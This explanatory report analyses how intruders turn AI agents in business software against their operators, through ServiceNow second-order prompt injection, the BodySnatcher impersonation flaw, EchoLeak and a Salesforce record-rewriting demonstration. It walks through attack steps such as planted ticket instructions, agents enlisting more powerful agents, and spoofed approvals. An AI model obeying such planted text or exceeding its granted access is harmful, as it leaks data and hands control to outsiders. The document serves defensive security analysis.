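# How intruders turn a company's AI agents against it through connected business software

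## How AI agents work inside business software and how an intruder can turn them

Many companies keep their working records in rented software. A vendor hosts the software, and its customers use it over the internet, each seeing only its own data. This arrangement is called software as a service (SaaS), and a product of this kind is a SaaS platform. Examples include ServiceNow, where employees file requests for IT help and other internal services; Salesforce, which holds customer records; and Slack, which carries internal messages.

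Vendors now offer AI agents on these platforms. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are small programs that do things like read a record or send an email. An agent that goes wrong may change a customer's address or give somebody a password, while a chatbot can only give a wrong answer. An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and on whose behalf it should act. An intruder is anyone, human or AI, who influences the agent without the operator's authority.

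Large firms are adopting agents quickly. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). These figures are self-reported and cover agents of every kind, including programming assistants, so the share of large firms with agents working on live records in a rented platform may well be lower.

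### From a request to an action

Suppose an employee on a company's IT help desk opens a ticket in ServiceNow and uses a side panel to ask the built-in assistant to summarise the ticket. One or more agents handle the request. ServiceNow's *Explore AI agents* defines an agent as a set of instructions for a language model together with the tools to accomplish a task. Someone at the company wrote those instructions in ordinary language or accepted the ones that came with the product.

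An orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents, decides which of them should work on the request and in what order. ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* gives eight to ten as the ideal number of agents to have available for one workflow; if there are more, another component shortlists the relevant ones. A summary needs only one agent. The model behind it receives the agent's standing instructions, a description of its tools and the employee's request, and produces a short piece of text that names a tool and the record to fetch. The model never accesses the database directly. Ordinary software reads the model's text, runs the tool and adds the full wording of the ticket to the model's input. The model then writes a summary, which the panel displays.

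The exchange now includes a third person, whoever filed the ticket. The model reads what that person wrote, and on many help desks almost anyone can file a ticket.

Longer tasks involve more agents. In ServiceNow's example of a password reset, one agent interprets the request, a second verifies the account details, a third runs a security check, and a fourth resets the password and notifies the user. Handing part of a task from one agent to another is called delegation. An agent that runs into difficulty partway through can also request help from the orchestrator, so the list of agents that will handle a request may not be settled when the employee submits it. Some agents use connectors, which are standing links to applications outside the platform, such as email or file storage. An operator can also set a trigger that starts an agent whenever a certain event occurs. The agent then runs without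 anyone typing a request, and possibly with nobody watching the panel.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

A tool has to act under some account. By default, a ServiceNow agent uses the account of whoever invoked it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* calls this the "dynamic user" setting. If a help-desk employee can read salary records, then in principle so can the agent that summarises her ticket. The operator can instead give the agent a standing account, an "AI user", whose roles stay the same whoever calls it. ServiceNow recommends this only for a specific need, mainly when an agent needs more rights than its callers have. Through such an agent, a person with few rights can trigger an action that she could not perform herself.

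A separate access list controls who may start an agent, but ServiceNow warns that this list does not affect what the agent can reach once it runs. When one agent calls another, the platform checks the second agent's access list against the identity the first agent runs under, not against the person who typed the request. An employee who may not start an agent directly could therefore reach it through an intermediate agent, if the operator has given that intermediate agent a more privileged account.

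Operators can limit which of a caller's roles an agent receives. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes a method in which the operator lists approved roles, and the agent gets only the caller's roles that are on the list. If an employee has roles for tickets, salaries and user accounts, and the list contains only the tickets role, the agent gets only that role. Without a mask, it gets every role in the employee's session. Masks do not work on AI users, which is a problem because operators usually create an AI user to give an agent more rights than its callers have.

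The remaining check is supervised execution, in which a person must approve an agent's action before it runs. The ServiceNow operator chooses this setting for each tool. One of Salesforce's assistants has a comparable step. According to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*, the assistant changes records with the current user's permissions, which the platform checks only once the user confirms the action.

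Apart from that human approval, all these controls are based on accounts and roles. They check whether the employee is allowed to send an email or edit a record, but they can't detect whether the instruction to do so came from her or from a sentence in the ticket.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The model can't easily settle it either. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces its output one token at a time. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes everything the model works from as a single continuous stream that contains the system's instructions, the user's questions, the earlier conversation, any retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which mark where each stretch of text comes from, such as the user or a tool. The help-desk ticket arrives under the tool label,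 so the model should treat it only as information. But the label is also text in the stream, and the model gives it weight only to the extent that it was trained to.

Prompt injection exploits this with text that an agent takes as an instruction even though the writer has no right to instruct the agent. The injection is indirect when the writer places the text in material the agent reads during its work, such as a ticket, an email or a web page. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score job applicants. One applicant has hidden a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, which he can do without an account on the recruiter's system.

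David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, chose his title because security engineers tend to think they have met this problem before, as SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for years intruders could type fragments of it into a web form and have the database run them as commands. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database engine cannot run the data. David C argues that this kind of fix won't work for a language model. It works for databases because the engine already treats commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

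Model developers have tried to teach the distinction anyway. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level and tells the model which instructions should prevail when they conflict. OpenAI also reports that training on conflicts between more and less trusted instructions makes models more resistant to injections in the output of tools. David C accepts that such techniques lower the chance that an injection will succeed, but they do not guarantee that it will fail. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

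It is less clear what goes wrong inside the model when an injection succeeds. The model might recognise the ticket as tool output and obey it anyway, or it might mistake the ticket's text for something with more authority. The output looks the same in both cases. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* favours the second explanation. How much a model confused one role with another predicted whether attacks would succeed, both in the paper's own diagnostic attack and in standard injections against agents. If this holds up, an agent can follow its rules about authority and still obey a planted sentence, because it has misjudged where the sentence came from.

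### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this problem the confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The company had given the compiler permission to write in the compiler's home directory so that it could keep a file of statistics about its own use. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

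A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy attributed the accident to the compiler acting for both the customer and the company, with no way to tell the operating system whose authority it was using for a given request. Tymshare first tried a command that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who has no right to write to the billing file has no such capability to give, so the debugging output cannot overwrite that file.

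The help-desk agent is in the compiler's position. It acts with the rights of the employee or of a standing account, on text from people who have neither set of rights. But its problem is harder to fix. In Tymshare's compiler, one piece of code wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging output, so a programmer could find the second piece and limit it to the customer's authority. An agent chooses its next action from the employee's request and the ticket together, and no line of code marks where the ticket's influence begins. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that the confusion will occur and to limit the damage. For an agent with tools, he takes the potential damage to be the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them.

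He also cites a rule of thumb, from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading an outside customer's ticket could then do only what the customer could do. By default, ServiceNow's agent instead has the rights of the person who asked it to read the ticket, regardless of who wrote it. This is understandable, since an assistant with a stranger's rights could not look up much for the employee it serves. But it means that an intruder who writes a ticket could gain the use of any rights the employee has and the intruder lacks.

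*Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes how such an attack looks to the operator afterwards. Its author, Park, works for Trend Micro, which sells security products, and he writes in a tone of warning. In his example, an agent that sorts support tickets has access to the company's database. It reads a planted ticket and posts the database's authentication tokens in a public comment thread, where the intruder collects them. This is exfiltration, the movement of data out of the organisation to the intruder. The database's permissions control which tables the agent can open, but don't restrict access to individual rows. The agent uses its own service account and tools that the operator has approved, so the audit log shows routine work.

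Park also reports that a related attack, which used a doctored passport image, was tested on 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and fully or partly succeeded against nearly every vendor. More generally, he argues that even if a model refuses a planted instruction nine times in ten, an intruder who can file ten tickets still has decent odds of success.

### Three routes to the company's data

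An intruder who wants access to what an agent can reach may plant text that redirects the agent, pose as someone whose instructions the agent follows, or steal the agent's credentials and use them directly.

Planting text requires the least access. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity at the 2025 Black Hat conference. Zenity's researchers planted a crafted record in a Salesforce customer database. When a salesperson asked the assistant, Einstein, about the latest cases, the agent read the record, treated its text as an instruction and replaced the customers' email addresses with addresses at a domain the attackers controlled. It could do this because it had standing permission to write, even though the salesperson's question required only reading. Salesforce fixed the flaw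 on 11 July 2025. Requiring a person to approve changes to contact records would at least have given someone a chance to object.

An early case in a production assistant was EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An intruder only had to send one email from outside the company. When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could draw on that email alongside internal files and give an answer that sent confidential data to the intruder's server, without anyone clicking anything (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before it was made public, and found no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

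This route exploits the assumption that a record contains only information. Planted text can also affect agents beyond the one that first reads it. AppOmni, a security company that specialises in SaaS platforms, uses the term second-order prompt injection for cases where the text leads one agent to enlist a more powerful one.

An intruder who poses as someone the agent obeys can give it orders under that person's name, and the agent carries them out because the platform has failed to verify the sender's identity. AppOmni found a ServiceNow flaw, known as BodySnatcher, that could have let an outsider with no login impersonate any user, including administrators, by knowing that user's email address. The outsider could then have taken charge of workflows with high privileges. Even a model that told instructions from data perfectly would not have prevented this, because the intruder's orders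 would have been instructions that appeared to come from the right person. Supervised execution also offers less protection here if the intruder can give the approval in the same employee's name.

Some agents are built to deal with the public, and an intruder can try both routes on them in an ordinary conversation. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* divides a customer-service agent's actions into public actions that need no login, such as answering a question about company policy, and private actions that require one, such as updating an account. A stranger is allowed to talk to such an agent, but becomes an intruder when he persuades it to take a private action, either by deceiving the model or by posing as a customer.

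An intruder can also bypass the model by stealing an access token, a digital key that lets software use an account without a fresh login. Connectors depend on these tokens so that nobody has to type a password each time an agent fetches a file. An intruder who gets hold of one can query the platform directly with whatever rights the token carries, as thieves have done in the real intrusions that a later section describes. Because the model never runs, training it in whom to obey can't prevent this attack. The operator's protection depends on how much each token can open, how long it lasts and whether anyone notices its use from an unfamiliar place.

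Only the first two routes turn the agent against its operator. The third is included because the agent is often why the token exists and has such wide rights. One route can also lead into another, as in Park's example, where the agent obeyed planted text and gave away a set of keys.

### What the vendor controls and what the operator sets

Several parties share responsibility for securing an agent. Under what Salesforce calls a "shared responsibility model", Salesforce provides the underlying platform with its encryption, access controls and threat detection, a framework that keeps agents to assigned topics and screens for abusive content, and some ready-made actions, including one that identifies a customer by email address. Administrators at the company using the agent have to decide which data it can see, define its topics and actions, and set up login checks for anything sensitive. ServiceNow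 likewise provides the tools for identities, masks and approvals, and the operator chooses the settings for each agent. On either platform, a separate company may have trained the model, including any tendency it has to give some instructions more authority than others. The operator cannot retrain that model but may be able to choose another. AppOmni counts a poor choice of model among the configuration weaknesses it found on ServiceNow.

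This division determines who can fix which problems. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and its customers did not have to do anything. An operator could not have changed how Copilot combined an outsider's email with internal files. But no vendor can know that a particular company's ticket-sorting agent should not read salary records, and if the administrator leaves the agent with every role its callers hold, the platform will apply that setting.

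Default settings fall between the vendor and the operator, because the vendor chooses them and the operator often keeps them without checking. AppOmni showed that planted text could lead ServiceNow agents to enlist one another. Its researcher Aaron Costello said this was not a bug in the AI but expected behaviour under certain default options. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that ServiceNow said the system worked as intended. The company left the behaviour unchanged and made its documentation clearer about the risks, so each operator had to find the settings and change them.

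## ServiceNow: a planted ticket that made one agent enlist another

The settings behind that disagreement determine how ServiceNow's agents find one another. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of SaaS security research, tested these settings in 2025 on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI features (called Otto in newer documentation). AppOmni published his account that November. The intruder in his test was a user who could do very little besides file tickets.

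### The test

Costello used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents and put them where only an administrator could use them. One categorises IT incidents, which involves summarising a ticket from several of its fields. The other manages records, and can read, create and update them in any of ServiceNow's task tables, including the one that holds incident tickets.

He then created a user who could file tickets but could not open anyone else's. Acting as this user, he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. According to the instructions, the agent had to fetch the description of another ticket, which the user had no right to see, and copy it into the user's own ticket before it could finish its real task. The instructions also allowed the agent to look for other agents if it could not do this alone.

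When the administrator started the first agent on this ticket, the agent followed the instructions in the description. It had no tool for changing records, so it enlisted the record-management agent, which read the forbidden ticket and copied its contents into the user's own ticket, where he could read them.

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. If an agent works alone, an attacker who plants an instruction can use only the tools of the agent that reads it. In Costello's test, the attacker could also use the tools of any agent the first one could enlist. With more complex planted text, Costello got agents to assign roles to a malicious user, including the administrator role. Where the company had set up outgoing email, he could also have agents send the contents of records to an outside address. He gives no success rate for any of these attacks, so the tests show that they are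 possible but not how reliably they work.

### Three defaults

Someone who builds a workflow on ServiceNow normally chooses the agents in it. When an agent can't complete a request alone, agent discovery lets it work with other agents without the builder choosing them. Two background components handle this. The ReAct Engine manages the flow of information between agents and assigns their tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. Costello writes that most users, and even administrators, don't know these components exist.

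The Orchestrator can find an agent only if three conditions hold, and in Costello's test ServiceNow's defaults met all three:

- The language model has to support discovery. Operators could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Azure OpenAI for conversational use, and both supported it.
- The agents have to belong to the same team. ServiceNow puts agents in one team automatically when an administrator deploys them to the same assistant, such as the standard Virtual Agent chat.
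- The agent has to be discoverable. ServiceNow marks it as discoverable when the administrator publishes it.

Publishing a record-management agent makes its tools available to every other agent on that assistant, including agents that routinely read text from strangers. The administrator who publishes it is probably thinking about which people will use it, and the label on the switch doesn't make the other agents' access obvious. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, updated in March 2026, explains that the assistant invokes a discoverable agent when the agent matches what a user has typed. In Costello's test, the need for a second agent came from the ticket, and the administrator had typed nothing about copying records.

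### Whose authority applied

By default, ServiceNow ran both agents with the administrator's rights, so the person who planted the text needed no rights to the forbidden ticket. The table shows the test from his first action to his last.

| Step | Whose rights applied | Why the platform allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The user files a ticket containing the planted text | The user's | He may file tickets |
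| The first agent reads the ticket | The administrator's | She may read any ticket |
| The Orchestrator selects the record-management agent | The administrator's | She may use that agent, and it is discoverable and in the same team |
| The second agent reads the forbidden ticket | The administrator's | She may read any ticket |
| The second agent copies the text into the user's ticket | The administrator's | She may edit any ticket |
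| The user opens his own ticket | The user's | The ticket is his |

The second agent, which AppOmni describes as more powerful, differed from the first only in having more powerful tools. Once the first agent obeyed the planted text, it was already carrying out the attacker's instructions with the administrator's rights. Enlisting the second agent added the ability to write data.

The access rules worked as ServiceNow designed them. The platform would have blocked the user from opening the forbidden ticket directly. But the rules on that ticket did not apply to a copy of its contents in another ticket, and an administrator is allowed to make such a copy. The attack exploited the assumption that an administrator wants whatever the administrator's agents do.

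More checks of the same kind would not have helped much. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) describes a sequence of six steps. The platform first compares the workflow's access list with the roles of whoever started it, then applies any role mask, which limits the roles the workflow may use. It repeats both steps for the agent, using the roles that remain, and again for the tool, although only some tools can have a mask. An administrator would pass every access list, and none of the six steps checks who wrote the text the agent is following.

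Role masking might have limited the damage in Costello's test, but it came after the test. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that it arrived in the December 2025 release as a required setting. A mask that excludes the power to assign roles should prevent the attack that made a malicious user an administrator. The copying is harder to prevent with a mask, because a record-management agent needs to read and update tickets, and those same permissions let it copy one ticket into another.

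### Why the injection protection did not help

Costello had ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on throughout. The protection is part of Now Assist Guardian, which uses a language model trained on known injection techniques to check the other models' inputs and outputs. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2026) states that it may not identify every attempt. Injections are hard to detect at a help desk because legitimate tickets often contain requests to look something up or change a record.

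The protection can also be on without blocking anything. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (July 2025 edition) says the feature detects and logs attempts, with blocking as an extra option. Costello does not specify which option he used, so the detector may have missed his text, or it may have logged the attempt without stopping the agents.

Two pages of ServiceNow's later documentation, both updated on 12 March 2026, give different defaults for handling a detected injection. The overview gives the default as logging and advises customers to study the logs before turning on blocking. The instructions page gives the default as both blocking and logging, except for platform and custom skills, which the customer may have to configure. Operators should therefore check their own settings to see which applies.

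### How far one planted ticket can reach

A list of the first agent's own tools would have given the administrator a poor idea of the risk. A better measure is the agent's reach, the union of its own permissions and those of every agent it can call, directly or through others. If P(b) is the set of things that agent b's tools can do, and C(a) contains agent a and every agent it can get to through any chain of calls, then

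R(a) = the union of P(b) over every agent b in C(a).

The calculation below is this report's own. It uses Costello's two agents and two invented ones based on his other tests, one that sends email outside the company and one that assigns roles. Together, the four agents have five permissions: reading records, creating records, updating records, sending email and assigning roles. In the first arrangement, all four share a team. In the second, the record-management and email agents share a team, and the categorising and role-assigning agents each have their own.

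| Agent | Own permissions | Reach in one shared team | Reach in separate teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorising | Read | All five | Read |
| Record management | Read, create, update | All five | Read, create, update, send email |
| Email | Send email | All five | Read, create, update, send email |
| Role assignment | Assign roles | All five | Assign roles |

The categorising agent can only read, but in the shared team it can get the other agents to do anything they are able to do. Had it been in a team of its own, Costello's planted ticket would have led at worst to a bad summary or to the administrator seeing a ticket she could open anyway. AppOmni recommends separating agents this way, so that each team contains only those needed for one specific task.

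Costello acknowledges that separating agents into teams leaves some risk. The record-management agent also reads tickets, and in the second arrangement it still shares a team with an agent that can send ticket contents outside. Operators would do better to put agents that read strangers' text on different teams from agents that can send data out. Teams can also affect one another through shared records. A planted instruction could lead one team's agent to write further instructions into a ticket that another team's agent later reads.

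Reach counts only tools, but the damage also depends on who starts the first agent. If all the agents run with that person's rights, U, the most that planted text can gain is the union of P(b) ∩ U, the permissions that both the agent's tools and the person's rights allow. For an employee who may only read records, that is one permission in either arrangement. For an administrator in the shared team, it is all five. The same ticket can therefore be almost harmless when that employee starts the agent but serious when an administrator does. This limit does not apply to an agent that runs under a standing account.

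Role masks add a third set, M(b), the permissions that the operator's list allows each agent. Even if the operator gives every agent exactly the permissions its job requires, the shared team still has a reach of five, because each permission is part of some agent's job. Such masks therefore help mainly when an agent's tools can do more than its job requires, as when a record-management agent for one department can edit every kind of task record.

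Masks would protect better if they carried over when one agent enlists another. A record-management agent enlisted by a categorising agent with a read-only mask could then only read, and the copying would fail. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026) describes access narrowing in this way when a workflow calls an agent and the agent calls a tool. It gives no rule for an agent that enlists another through discovery, so operators would have to test that case themselves.

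### A feature or a flaw

Costello had demonstrated the attack to ServiceNow's security team and sent them a draft of his post before publishing it. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported in early 2026 that ServiceNow clarified its documentation, emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents, and credited Costello and AppOmni. ServiceNow left discovery on by default. AdExchanger contrasts this with how quickly ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher, the flaw that let an outsider impersonate a user.

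There is a reasonable case for ServiceNow's position. AdExchanger points out that agents with narrow skills are useful because they can combine to handle larger jobs. Connecting them by hand would be less convenient, and customers who bought Now Assist for its automation might see disconnected agents as a fault.

Costello thinks discovery should be opt-in, so that agents cannot enlist one another until the operator decides they should. He told AdExchanger that the only way to fix the problem "would be to put a human in the loop", but conceded that this would undercut the automation. In his own post, he writes that the attack works only when tools run without approval, so any tool that can read or change records or send email should run under supervised execution. He also warns about a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run autonomously if one of them does, which ServiceNow lists as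 off by default.

In Costello's test, supervised execution would have shown the administrator a proposed change to a ticket that she had not asked anyone to change. The later section on defences considers whether people notice such changes when they approve actions all day. But supervision was not "the only way" to prevent this attack, since putting the agents in separate teams would have kept the categorising agent from finding one that could edit records. Approval is the broader remedy because it also covers agents that have good reason to work together.

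ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2026) recommends supervision for sensitive or critical actions. Elsewhere, ServiceNow writes that even the best-designed agents need supervision, and names prompt injection as a growing threat. ServiceNow and Costello therefore largely agree about what a careful operator should do, but disagree about which defaults should apply when an operator does nothing. Costello has the better argument here, because the defaults he found let agents call one another although nobody had decided that they should, and an operator can't weigh the risks of a connection it doesn't know exists. Making collaboration opt-in would still let companies turn it on, but it wouldn't protect those that did, so they would still need approval or separate teams.

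AppOmni has a commercial interest in the dispute. On 19 November 2025, it announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and blocks prompt injections (AppOmni, 2025), and Costello's post recommends the product several times. This interest casts little doubt on the mechanism, since ServiceNow confirmed that its agents behave this way, but it calls for more caution about claims of how many companies are in danger. The Hacker News quotes Costello as saying that organisations which don't examine their configurations closely are "likely already at risk", but he doesn't say how many companies are exposed or give an example of an intruder who has used the technique.

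His advice on monitoring, which is useful even without the product, is to compare the task a person gave with the tools the agents then used. In his test, a request to categorise one ticket led to a read and a write across two tickets. That is easier to see in a joint record of the whole job than in each agent's separate log, where both actions look like normal work. Interagency guidance on AI agents, as summarised by the law firm Reed Smith, similarly recommends combining the logs of individual agents into one that people can read. It also warns that a compromised agent with few permissions can affect one with more when the second takes the first one's output as its input.

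Little independent testing shows how common or severe the problem is. AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, the ServiceNow entry in a public index hosted at MIT, lists a bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme, but its compilers found no safety evaluations by the company and no third-party tests or audits. ServiceNow may have done such work without publishing it. Under known incidents, the index lists only AppOmni's findings, which it classes as risk research.

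### What has changed since

ServiceNow has tightened several controls on its agents, mostly on who may start them and which roles they use. Besides role masking, its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* for the Zurich release list a change to the default access rules for agents and their workflows. On newly activated systems, these rules now deny access unless the operator grants it, whereas previously they allowed it. This would keep out users who shouldn't be able to start an agent, but it would not have stopped Costello's attack, in which an administrator who was allowed to start the agent did so.

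The same release notes describe a kill switch for runaway agents, but a single planted ticket that an agent reads once would not trigger it. The switch is meant to prevent wasted usage, and it looks for records that repeatedly start the same agent on the same objective. ServiceNow says that by default it only issues warnings, and that it needs at least 25 records that have each set off an agent repeatedly before it treats the pattern as runaway. ServiceNow's standard email alerts cover spikes in usage, repeated delays and slow tools, so they would probably miss the planted ticket too.

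It is less clear whether discovery itself is still on by default. AdExchanger found that discovery was on by default in early 2026. ServiceNow's March 2026 page on Assistant Designer describes the switch that makes an agent discoverable but doesn't give its default. According to ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent* (2025), an administrator who offers an agent through Virtual Agent must select the assistants that may invoke it. The administrator is deliberately choosing where people can use the agent, but if ServiceNow still groups agents by assistant, that choice also determines which other agents can enlist it. Another setting can keep Virtual Agent from using AI agents at all, but by default it leaves that decision to the software that routes requests.

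By default, an agent built with ServiceNow's development kit goes to both the Now Assist panel and Virtual Agent, though the developer can choose the panel alone. If each channel still forms its own team, the agent joins two teams without anyone having considered which other agents are in them. ServiceNow keeps tables of teams and their members, so an administrator can look up which agents share a team and work out what each one can reach.

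## ServiceNow: an intruder who gave agents orders under an employee's name

Costello's planted ticket did nothing until someone with more rights than its author started an agent on it. In October 2025, he found a ServiceNow flaw that removed the need to wait for that person. The flaw, called BodySnatcher and listed as CVE-2025-12420 in the public catalogue of security flaws, let an outsider with no account send orders directly to an agent under an employee's name.

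### How an outsider could pass for an employee

The way in was Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which follows fixed scripts called topics. It matches an employee's message to a topic, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket, and can do only what the topic's developer scripted. Companies can connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so staff can, for example, order a laptop without logging in to ServiceNow.

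When a message arrives from one of those applications, ServiceNow has to verify that the application is approved and identify the employee who is writing. AppOmni explains that the application can prove its identity with a stored credential, which works like a password. ServiceNow can then automatically match the person to a ServiceNow account, and everything in the conversation happens under that account.

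ServiceNow later added connections of this kind so that outside AI agents could communicate with its own, but both checks on these connections were weak. The credential never changed and was the same for every customer, so anyone who learned it could pose as an approved application at any company where the connections were active. ServiceNow identified the employee by email address alone, and it treated anyone who supplied an existing user's address as that user for the rest of the conversation. This let an intruder bypass the company's multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, and its single sign-on, which sends staff through one central login.

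Asking only for an email address might be tolerable if the connecting application belonged to the company and could be trusted to identify its users accurately. But every customer shared the same credential, so using it could not prove that an application met either condition. Costello assumes that ServiceNow wanted to spare users an extra login.

### From a chat message to an administrator account

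Costello found a topic whose purpose was to run AI agents, so an intruder posing as an employee could do more than with a chatbot that only follows scripts. Customers could not open this topic in the tool they normally use to inspect topics, so he worked from its underlying code. ServiceNow had hidden parts of that code, so some of his description is a best guess.

Through this topic, a user could run any active agent they had permission to use, even in a channel where no administrator had made agents available. Most people had thought this was possible only during testing. The chatbot's interface led to the topic without a login, although ServiceNow's separate interface for requests from outside agents, which led to the same topic, required one.

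He also needed an agent that could do something useful for him. ServiceNow supplied customers of its AI products with example agents, including a Record Management agent that could create a record in any table. User accounts and role assignments are records too, so an administrator could use this agent to create another administrator account.

In his test, Costello gave an administrator's email address and asked the agent in ordinary language to create a user and assign it the administrator role. He could not read the agent's replies, which went to an address fixed in the platform's settings. That would have made two separate requests awkward, because the second needed the new account's identifier. He put both requests in one message, and the agent carried the identifier over itself. He then set a password through the normal password-reset process and logged in.

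The agent's tool for creating records ran under supervised execution, so the agent stopped before each step and asked for approval. It sent these requests to Costello, whom it treated as the administrator. He never saw them, but he knew roughly when they would come and sent his approval in the administrator's name, once for the account and once for the role. Requiring approval would have helped only if the administrator had to give it somewhere the intruder could not reach, such as a session with its own login.

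The agent received the instruction through the channel meant for instructions, from an account entitled to give it, with no hidden text involved. A prompt injection filter would have had little to detect, because creating accounts and assigning roles are ordinary tasks for an administrator.

Blocking the last step would not have been enough either. If a company had required everyone to log in through single sign-on, Costello could not have logged in to his new account. But he argues that an intruder could have told the agent to allow direct logins, or to build a new interface to the data that required no login.

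Such an attack would also be hard to reconstruct. Costello told TechInformed that investigators can't tell from conversation logs whether somebody impersonated the user who started the conversation. They would see what appeared to be an administrator asking an agent for a new account and approving it twice. Costello suggests checking whether the request came from the administrator's usual internet address and whether the new account has an email address outside the company.

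### The score and the patch

MITRE's catalogue entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score reflects that the attack works over the internet, is not complex, and requires no account and no action by the victim. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow replaced the shared credential, removed the Record Management agent and, on 30 October, deployed the fix to most of the customer systems it hosts, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. Companies that run ServiceNow on their own servers received a patch to install themselves. The public entry did not appear until 12 January 2026. Costello told the news site The Stack that, according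 to ServiceNow, the delay gave those companies time to patch.

ServiceNow has said it has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the patch, and CISA recorded no exploitation in January. This is only somewhat reassuring, because exploitation of this flaw would not show up plainly in the logs.

The number of companies exposed is uncertain. Costello told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because all of them receive the agent by default, but according to his own post, the example agents come with ServiceNow's AI application, so customers without it would not have had the agent. AppOmni reports that nearly half of its own Fortune 100 customers use Now Assist and Virtual Agent. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use ServiceNow, but that figure is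 for the whole platform.

Customers could do little about the original flaw because, Costello told The Stack, they depended on the vendor. But they could recreate it by connecting their own application with the same loose account linking and giving an agent the same broad powers. AppOmni therefore advises them to require multi-factor authentication whenever ServiceNow links an outside identity to an account. It warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the script that does the linking must also carry out the check. It also recommends reviewing each agent before it goes live and switching off unused agents, since Costello's route could run an active agent even if no one had deployed it to any channel. ServiceNow's tool for overseeing AI systems, AI Control Tower, flags agents idle for more than 90 days.

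### What the agent added

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". Several news reports, including TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, repeated the claim and attributed it to the researchers. AppOmni does not compare the flaw with any others to support the ranking. The score of 9.3 can't support it either, because the scale measures how easy an attack is and how much damage it could do, whether or not AI is involved.

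Snyk's *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026) attributes the flaw to "classic application security issues": a credential written into the product, an identity check that accepted an email address, and a failure to restrict who could use a powerful function. Snyk says the agent amplified these failures but did not cause them. Snyk sells tools that look for such mistakes in software, so, like AppOmni, it has a commercial interest in its own diagnosis.

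One way to judge between them is to change one part of the attack at a time. Costello demonstrated the result in the table's third row and the message to support staff in the first row. The other results are inferences from how the parts work.

| Identity check | Most powerful agent available | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Email address only | None | Message support staff as any employee, and start the chatbot's fixed topics |
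| Email address only | One that can only summarise tickets | Request summaries, which would be sent somewhere the outsider can't read |
| Email address only | Record Management | Create an administrator account and log in |
| Real login required | Record Management | Nothing directly, though planted text might still reach the agent |

AppOmni describes the risk in the first row as "relatively minimal". Costello showed that he could write to a company's human support staff as an administrator and ask for an account for a contractor. A support worker might have created it. But if she had asked a question first, it would have gone to the same address, which he couldn't read, so he could not have answered. The agent also asked questions, but it accepted a bare "go ahead" from the same account.

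That estimate could be too low for some companies. If a company had written a topic that granted access whenever an administrator asked, an impostor could have used it without any AI agent. AppOmni also has some reason to understate the risk in this row, because a lower risk without the agent makes the agent seem more important. Still, the gap between the first and third rows is large. At a company whose topics could do little, the agent expanded what an impostor could do from sending a misleading message to controlling the whole platform.

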